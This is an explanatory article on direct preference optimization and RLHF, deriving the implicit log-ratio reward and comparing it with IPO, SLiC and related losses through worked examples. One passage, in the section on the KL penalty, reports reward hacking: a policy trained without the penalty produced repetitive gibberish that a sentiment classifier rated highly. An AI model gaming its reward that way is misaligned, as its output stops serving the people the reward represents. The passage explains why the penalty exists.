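# The implicit reward shared by DPO and related methods

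## Preference pairs, reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models and the first ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers first train a separate network to score responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. DPO needs no scoring network because it computes the score, or reward, from the language model itself. To get the reward for a response, DPO divides the probability the model assigns to it by the probability a fixed reference model assigns to it, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant. This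 quantity is called the implicit reward, and it is derived from the mathematics of RLHF. Many later methods keep the implicit reward but change the formula they apply to it.

### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. To get the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out:

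$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the t-th of the response's T tokens, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and π is the model, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A policy in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In this literature, the policy is the language model being trained, written $\pi_\theta$, where θ stands for its adjustable weights.

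Suppose the prompt is an offer to book a table and the response has three tokens: "Yes", "please" and a marker that ends the response. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, so the whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. The natural logarithms of the three token probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1.

Another model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and so give the response a probability of 0.05. The policy makes the response twice as likely, so the two log-probabilities differ by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the other model is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy before preference training, this difference is the log-ratio, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

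Real responses are much longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for the usual number formats, while its log-probability is a manageable −139. An extra token can't raise the log-probability, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

Computing the log-probability of an existing response is also much faster than generating a new one. The network can output the probabilities for all positions in an existing response in a single pass, but it has to generate a new response one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

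### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described an early application of RLHF to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They first asked people for absolute scores, but found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Their experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

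Comparisons are noisy as well. When the researchers on that project each picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers picking the better of two summaries of a Reddit post agreed 73% of the time. If careful people disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs, a preference model should predict the probability that each text is preferred, not just pick a winner.

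The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y), a single number, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on their two rewards, here $r_1$ and $r_2$, as follows:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. σ(0) is 0.5, large positive inputs give values near 1, and large negative inputs give values near 0. With rewards of 2.0 and 0.8, the difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) = 1/(1 + 0.30) ≈ 0.77. Under the model, about 77 labelers in 100 would pick the response with the higher reward.

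Rewards of 12.0 and 10.8 also give a probability of 0.77. Only the difference enters the formula, so comparison data cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards for a given prompt. DPO depends on this freedom to shift all of a prompt's rewards by the same amount. Assigning each response a single number also limits which preferences the model can represent. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the model implies that most prefer A to C, so it cannot represent a population in which most prefer C to A.

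### The three stages of RLHF

The standard example of the full procedure is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The developers collected demonstrations of good responses to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to make those responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. It also rewards the model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. The SFT model is the starting point for the policy and also serves as the reference model.

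Next comes the explicit reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses each, and every ranking yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs. The reward model is itself a language model, here a copy of the SFT model, except that its last layer outputs one number in place of a probability for each token. Training adjusts its weights φ to minimize the average over all pairs of

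$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the labeler's choice. For rewards of 2.0 and 0.8, the loss is 0.26 if the labeler chose the response with the higher reward and 1.46 if the labeler chose the other one.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human choices. They split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models matched 72.4% of choices by labelers who had supplied training data and 69.6% of choices by those who had not. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler's choices would. The models' scores, which the next stage of training maximizes, still conflict with more than a quarter of individual choices.

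The last stage is reinforcement learning. It needs prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) but no further human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training changes the policy so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

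The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses to prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The other term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It uses the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes it as the average log-ratio over responses that the policy generates:

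$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The positive constant β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 2.0 and B with reward 0.8, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the average reward is 1.40. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2 raises the average to 1.76, a gain of 0.36. The log-ratios are 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, and their average under the policy, the KL divergence, is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.19. At β = 1 the gain exceeds the penalty of 0.19, so the new policy is better than the reference model, but at β = 3 the penalty rises to 0.58 and the reference model is better.

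Without the KL penalty, training can produce gibberish that earns a high reward. Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty when training a model to continue stories in a positive tone, with an automatic sentiment classifier supplying the reward. The model wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output still resulted in gibberish.

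A reward model is only reliable on text like its training data, and without the KL penalty, a policy will drift towards responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty also encourages the policy to keep exploring rather than collapse onto a single kind of answer.

In practice, developers fold the penalty into the reward, so that each response earns the reward model's score minus β times its own log-ratio. The three-token response above has a log-ratio of 0.69, so a β of 0.1 lowers its reward by 0.069. InstructGPT's training applied the penalty token by token, which gives the same total because a log-probability is a sum over tokens. RLHF thus subtracts the scaled log-ratio from the reward. DPO starts from the objective's exact analytical solution, in which the same quantity represents the reward itself.

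### Sampling, PPO and the models in memory

Supervised training is simple because the text is fixed, so the loss is a smooth function of the weights and its gradient gives the direction in which to change them. The RLHF objective is harder because it averages over responses that the policy produces. Computing that average exactly would mean summing over every possible response. The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained wrote 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10¹¹³ candidates. A gradient also cannot pass through the choice of a token, because a small change in the weights either leaves the choice as it was or replaces it with a different token.

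Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected. The objective concerns the current policy, so responses from an earlier version soon go out of date and training needs new ones throughout. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled responses in one training run.

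The usual algorithm for the updates is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017. To determine what counts as "better than expected", PPO uses a value model, or critic, a network that takes the prompt and an unfinished response and predicts how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is roughly the reward that followed minus this prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

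PPO also limits the size of each step. For every token, it computes the ratio between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the sample. Once this ratio has left a narrow range, say 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. This lets PPO safely make several passes over one batch before it needs new samples. The ratio differs from the log-ratio to the reference model because it compares the policy with a recent version of itself, while the reference model stays fixed.

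PPO-based RLHF uses four networks: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. *OPPO* (2025) describes each training step as generation, scoring and training in sequence, and proposes a faster version. The policy and the value model both change during training, so they need memory for gradients and optimizer state as well as their weights. The other two only process text, so they don't need this extra memory.

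The networks can all be large. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, value model and reward model the same size. They kept the value model's weights separate from the policy's because early updates to a shared network partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pretraining. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) report that PPO needs more than three times as much memory as SFT. Some later algorithms omit the value model, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they still sample responses during training.

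Developers put up with the trouble of reinforcement learning from human feedback because it gives good results. Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In the summarization work, summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size.

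Apart from the demonstrations used for SFT, all the human information in the procedure comes from the preference pairs. The reward model learns from those pairs to score responses, and the sampling loop uses the scores to update the policy. Both responses in a pair already exist as text, so the policy and the reference model can each compute their log-probabilities without generating anything. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a loss built from those log-probabilities alone can optimize the same KL-regularized objective, with no reward model and no sampling during training.

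## DPO: how a reward becomes a log-probability ratio

The last stage of RLHF searches for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty. This search requires reinforcement learning, but a short formula, known before DPO, gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward for which any given policy is best. That reward is β times the log-ratio, plus a term that cancels in comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

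### The optimal policy for a given reward

Fix one prompt x and a reward function r(x, y). The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so both terms of the RLHF objective are averages over the same responses and combine into one. With $h_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of a policy π, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\, h_\pi(x,y)\big]$$

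Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Writing out the log-ratio, and r/β as the logarithm of its own exponential, then puts the reward in the denominator:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values over all responses need not add up to 1. Their sum is the partition function:

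$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a proper distribution, π*, and leaves a correction of −log Z(x):

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \min_\pi \; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on π, so the choice of π affects only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π*.

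The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example with two possible responses, A has reward 2.0, B has reward 0.8, and each has a probability of 0.5 under the reference model. At β = 1, the products are 3.69 and 1.11, Z(x) is 4.81, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.77. At β = 3 it gives A only 0.60, and at β = 0.1 more than 0.9999. The objective's maximum is β log Z(x), which is 1.57 at β = 1. The reference model scores 1.40, and the policy with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for A and B comes within 0.003 of the maximum.

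A year before DPO, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted the formula as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They pointed out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also noted that a real language model may not be able to represent π*.

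### Why nobody could compute Z(x)

The formula does not give a usable model by itself, because computing the probability of even one response under π* requires Z(x), a sum over every possible response. That sum has too many terms to compute, as does the average in the RLHF objective.

Estimating Z(x) by sampling is impractical. Z(x) is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference model, and the exponential gives rare, high-scoring responses enormous weight. At β = 0.1, a response with a reward of 3 has $e^{30}$ (about 10¹³) times the weight of one with a reward of 0. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) found in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that when rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z(x) would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. In that case, most of the average comes from responses that score around ten standard deviations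 above the mean, and no feasible sample would contain one.

Their own method makes Z(x) computable by changing the reward. It replaces a response's score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 regardless of the original scores, so Z(x) is $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ for every prompt. DPO instead removes Z(x) by subtraction.

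### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the two-response example at β = 1, the log-ratios are 0.43 for A and −0.77 for B. Adding log Z(x) = 1.57 to each recovers the original rewards of 2.0 and 0.8.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

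$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big)$$

This expresses the probability of a human choice through two language models, with no explicit reward and no sum over responses. The optimal policy π* is still unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts θ to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. With $h_\theta$ for the log-ratio of $\pi_\theta$ and ρ for the difference between its values for the two responses, the loss is

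$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\rho)\big], \qquad \rho = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of the network's output $r_\phi$. Training with it is reward modelling, and no reinforcement learning step is needed afterwards because $\pi_\theta$ is already the optimal policy for the fitted reward. That optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and for the implicit reward the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the reference model cancels and leaves $\pi_\theta$.

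The partition term cancels only when a prompt has at least two responses. It also cancels for rankings of several responses, for which Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of the loss from the Plackett-Luce model, the extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings. When each prompt has a single rated response, the term does not cancel and, according to *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024), must be learned explicitly. Other pairwise methods keep the margin βρ and replace −log σ with a different function.

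### Equivalent rewards and Theorem 1

An explicit reward model can assign any numbers, whereas the implicit reward comes from probabilities that must add up to 1. When A and B are the only responses, no policy can have implicit rewards of 2.0 for A and 0.8 for B, because it would have to make both more likely than the reference model does. DPO might therefore seem able to learn only some of the rewards available to RLHF.

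Rafailov and colleagues proved that this restriction loses no generality in principle. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Two lemmas show why this difference does not matter.

Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities (Lemma 1) because the shift f(x) cancels in the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model, just as β log Z(x) does.

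By Lemma 2, equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Shifting the reward by f(x) multiplies both the numerator of π* and the normalizer Z(x) by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. An algorithm for finding the optimal policy can therefore use any reward in the class.

By Theorem 1, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy π. The proof is to subtract β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class. The result is still in the class because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and by the inversion formula it equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At β = 1, the rewards 2.0 and 0.8 become 0.43 and −0.77, as do the equivalent rewards 12.0 and 10.8.

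Each class contains only one log-ratio reward. Suppose the log-ratio rewards of two policies π and π′ differed by f(x). Then $\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response. Both sides must sum to 1 over all responses, so f(x) must be zero. Comparisons don't determine the reward's level for each prompt, but the log-ratio form fixes it by selecting the reward for which Z(x) = 1.

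A side benefit of this choice is that the implicit reward needs no baseline, because its β log Z(x) term is already zero. Rafailov and colleagues interpret that term as a value function for the reference model, a measure of how much reward is available for a prompt. Leaving it out of PPO's reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can make the gradient estimates very noisy, which is why PPO trains a critic or subtracts some other baseline.

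The theorem assumes that β is positive, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum over this full set, which they call "a general non-parametric policy class". A network with a fixed architecture can represent only some of these distributions, so DPO and RLHF can produce different policies even from the same preferences.

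The equivalence also holds only for shifts, not for changes of scale. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying a reward by c at fixed β has the same effect on the optimal policy as replacing β with β/c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derived the log-ratio reward without the RLHF objective. They assumed that the chosen responses come from the reference model and the rejected ones from another policy, whose relation to the reference model mirrors the reference model's relation to the target policy. They proved that, under this assumption, preference training recovers the target policy only if the reward is β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. In an experiment on synthetic data built to satisfy the assumption,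 training with the DPO reward came closer to the target policy than training with four alternative objectives. This supports the log-ratio on data of that kind but doesn't establish that human preference data have this structure.

### A worked pair

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40. After some training with β = 0.1, the policy gives them −43 and −46.

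| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −42 | −40 | −2 |
| Policy log-probability | −43 | −46 | 3 |
| Log-ratio | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |

The margin is 0.5, so the modelled probability that a labeler prefers the chosen response is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. Before training, the policy was a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards were zero, the preference probability was 0.5 and the loss was log 2, or 0.69. Every DPO run that starts from its reference model has this initial loss, whatever the data.

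Both responses have become less likely. The chosen one has about 37% of its original probability and the rejected one about 0.25%. The loss has still fallen, because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If both policy log-probabilities were 10 higher, or both 10 lower, the loss would still be 0.47.

Because β is low, moderate preferences require large changes in probability. A preference probability of 0.9 requires a margin of 2.2, so at β = 0.1 the log-ratios must differ by 22. The policy would have to multiply the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $e^{22}$, or about 3.6 billion.

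In this pair, the reference model originally favoured the rejected response by a factor of $e^2$, about 7. The inversion formula shows how much reward it takes to overturn such a ranking. For the optimal policy,

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected response's is −2 under the reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the chosen response more often only if its reward is more than 0.2 higher. If its reward is 0.1 higher, the gap moves from −2 to −1, and the optimal policy still produces the rejected response more often.

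Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from such cases that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy ranks the chosen response first in every pair. The derivation doesn't need that condition. The Bradley-Terry substitution uses the change in the gap relative to the reference model, which is positive in the example even though the final gap is negative. Yang and colleagues observe that RLHF's optimal policy also ranks the rejected response first here. Their condition is still a useful warning that, with a poor enough reference model, the optimum of the objective shared by DPO and RLHF can contradict the labels.

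### The gradient

The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference model's log-probabilities are constants during training, so they drop out when one differentiates the margin, and the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\rho)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

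(An appendix to the 2023 paper prints this formula with the two responses exchanged in the weight. The main text has it right.)

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the two terms in the bracket push the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one with equal weight. The factor σ(−βρ) scales both terms. It is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is better, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly count for more. In the worked pair, the factor starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.38. It would be 0.88 at a margin βρ of −2, and 0.02 at a margin of 4, where the pair contributes almost nothing.

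Rafailov and colleagues regard this weighting as essential. They compared DPO with an "unlikelihood" baseline that simply raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. That objective doesn't limit the downward push, because a log-probability can fall indefinitely. On Reddit summarization, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. In DPO, the weight shrinks as the margin grows, so the push on a pair weakens once the policy has separated the two responses.

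It is less certain whether the weight should concentrate on the worst-ranked pairs. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the DPO loss by a factor that reduces the influence of badly ranked pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, this raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 48.2% to 54.7%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 20.6% to 22.5%. Putting more weight on badly ranked pairs instead gave worse results than DPO. The two modifications also differed in strength, so direction may not explain the whole difference, but the results count against the idea that more emphasis on mistakes is always better.

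### What β does during training

In the RLHF objective, β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a lower β should make the policy move further. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, accordingly describes β as explicitly setting the KL distance in DPO. However, β sets the KL distance of the optimal policy only when the reward is fixed, and real training runs stop before they reach the optimum.

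In the gradient formula, β appears in front as well as inside the weight. At the start of training, where ρ = 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to ρ is −β/2, so a smaller β also means smaller steps. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) measured this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Over a 20-fold range of β, the initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%.

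The final distance from the reference model did not simply shrink as β grew. At the lowest values of β the policy hardly moved. The KL divergence peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and was down to 0.54 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov explains the pattern by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once the derivative falls below some tolerance τ. Setting βσ(−βρ) equal to τ gives the point where ρ stops growing:

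$$\rho_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

For β below 2τ, the gradient is too weak from the start to move the model. As β increases past 2τ, the stopping point rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. These values of β are far below the usual 0.1, and adaptive optimizers such as AdamW rescale their steps, which hides much of the effect. Kruzhilov found that the model also failed to move under AdamW at very small β.

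Loss values are also hard to compare between runs with different β. Recomputing the loss for the worked pair with β = 0.5 gives a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08 instead of 0.47, although the policy is the same.

β carries an assumption about the labelers too. The standard Bradley-Terry formula fixes how consistently people choose the response with the higher reward. If one lets that noise vary, Kruzhilov notes, the β in the DPO loss is the KL coefficient divided by the noise scale. So the same β can represent a heavy penalty with noisy labelers or a light penalty with consistent ones.

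### The 2023 experiments

In the original DPO procedure, two responses per prompt are sampled from the reference model, and people label which one they prefer. Most users instead take an existing preference dataset, whose responses may come from a different model. If the SFT model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference, so that its outputs are closer to the text in the dataset. Their default settings were β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

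The most controlled experiment in the DPO paper used IMDb film reviews. A GPT-2 model was given the first few words of a review and had to complete it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. They sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label the six possible preference pairs per opening.

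The experiment used 22 training runs across all the methods, varying how far the policy could move from the reference model, and evaluated the policies every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier that computed the reward. Since PPO and DPO pursue the same objective, DPO's advantage came from optimizing it better. However, the test was small, with only four KL targets for PPO, and its reward was far simpler than human judgement.

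The summarization experiment used Reddit posts and the human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's at higher temperatures.

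The choice of judge affected this comparison. Human evaluators preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, and 47% when they did not. Rafailov and colleagues used the instructions that asked for concision in their main results because GPT-4's judgments then agreed better with people's overall, and because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer, more repetitive summaries. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in preference training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

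"Direct Preference Optimization" tested DPO on dialogue by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the dataset's chosen responses, according to GPT-4. The researchers had no working PPO model for comparison, because they couldn't get a publicly available one to outperform the base model. As a substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 responses per prompt and kept the one an explicit reward model scored highest. DPO matched or slightly exceeded this method.

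These results showed that DPO could compete with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters with almost no tuning, but left open whether it would work on much larger ones. According to Lambert, wider use took some months, while people worked out that DPO needs suitable data and unusually low learning rates. Zephyr-β, an open chat model released in October 2023, started the trend. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, the Tülu 2 and 3 models and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B were later trained with DPO or one of its variants. Nemotron 4 340B has more than fifty times as many parameters as the largest model in the original experiments.

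## IPO and SLiC: the same reward under a different loss

DPO applies the logistic loss, −log σ, to the margin βρ. The implicit reward does not depend on the choice of loss, so other functions can replace the logistic. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared function of the margin. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), in its later form, uses a hinge, which falls linearly to zero and stays there.

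Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, wrote all three methods as a single formula, which they call GPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big]$$

They took candidates for f from the statistical literature on classification and found three that no published preference method had used. The table gives each loss and its slope for the example pair from the previous section, where β = 0.1, ρ = 5 and the margin is 0.5.

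| Loss | f(βρ) | Method | Value at 0.5 | Slope at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | DPO | 0.47 | −0.38 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βρ) | SLiC | 0.50 | −1 |
| Squared | (βρ − 1)² | IPO | 0.25 | −1 |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | none | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − βρ)² | none | 0.25 | −1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(βρ))² | none | 0.14 | −0.18 |

The slope, multiplied by β, determines how strongly training pushes the two responses apart. The exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The truncated quadratic equals the squared loss up to a margin of 1 and is zero beyond it. The Savage loss is (1 − σ(βρ))², the squared gap between the modelled preference probability and 1. Switching losses only requires changing the line of code that computes f.

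### Preference learning as binary classification

A binary classifier predicts one of two labels for an input. In Tang and colleagues' formulation, the input is a pair of responses, the label records which one the labeler chose, and the prediction is the sign of the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. The 0-1 loss counts wrong predictions, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Statisticians therefore minimize a substitute, usually a convex function of the margin.

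Tang and colleagues require the convex function f to satisfy f′(0) < 0, meaning that the loss must be falling at a margin of zero. Training begins at that margin when the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the condition ensures that the first step favours the chosen response. The convex function (βρ)² does not meet the condition because its minimum is at zero, so training would never move the policy away from the reference model.

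The condition also gives the prediction the right sign. Suppose a share p of labelers prefer response A to response B, and let u be the margin in favour of A. The average loss is p f(u) + (1 − p) f(−u), and its slope at u = 0 is (2p − 1) f′(0). If most labelers prefer A, this slope is negative, so a convex f has its minimum at a positive margin. Statisticians call this property Bayes consistency. The Savage loss, which Tang and colleagues list as convex, is convex only for margins above about −0.69, but it still gives the right sign because its average is smallest when σ(u) = p.

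The margin that minimizes the loss depends on which loss is used. If 80% of labelers prefer A, the logistic and Savage losses are smallest at a margin of 1.39, the hinge at 1, the exponential at 0.69, and the squared and truncated quadratic losses at 0.6.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what the accuracy of this classifier measures. A prediction is correct if the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference model, even if the policy still produces the other response more often. Standard results for the logistic loss imply that this accuracy is below the best possible value by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. This guarantee is loose, since a policy whose loss is 0.02 above the minimum could still be 20 percentage points short of the best accuracy.

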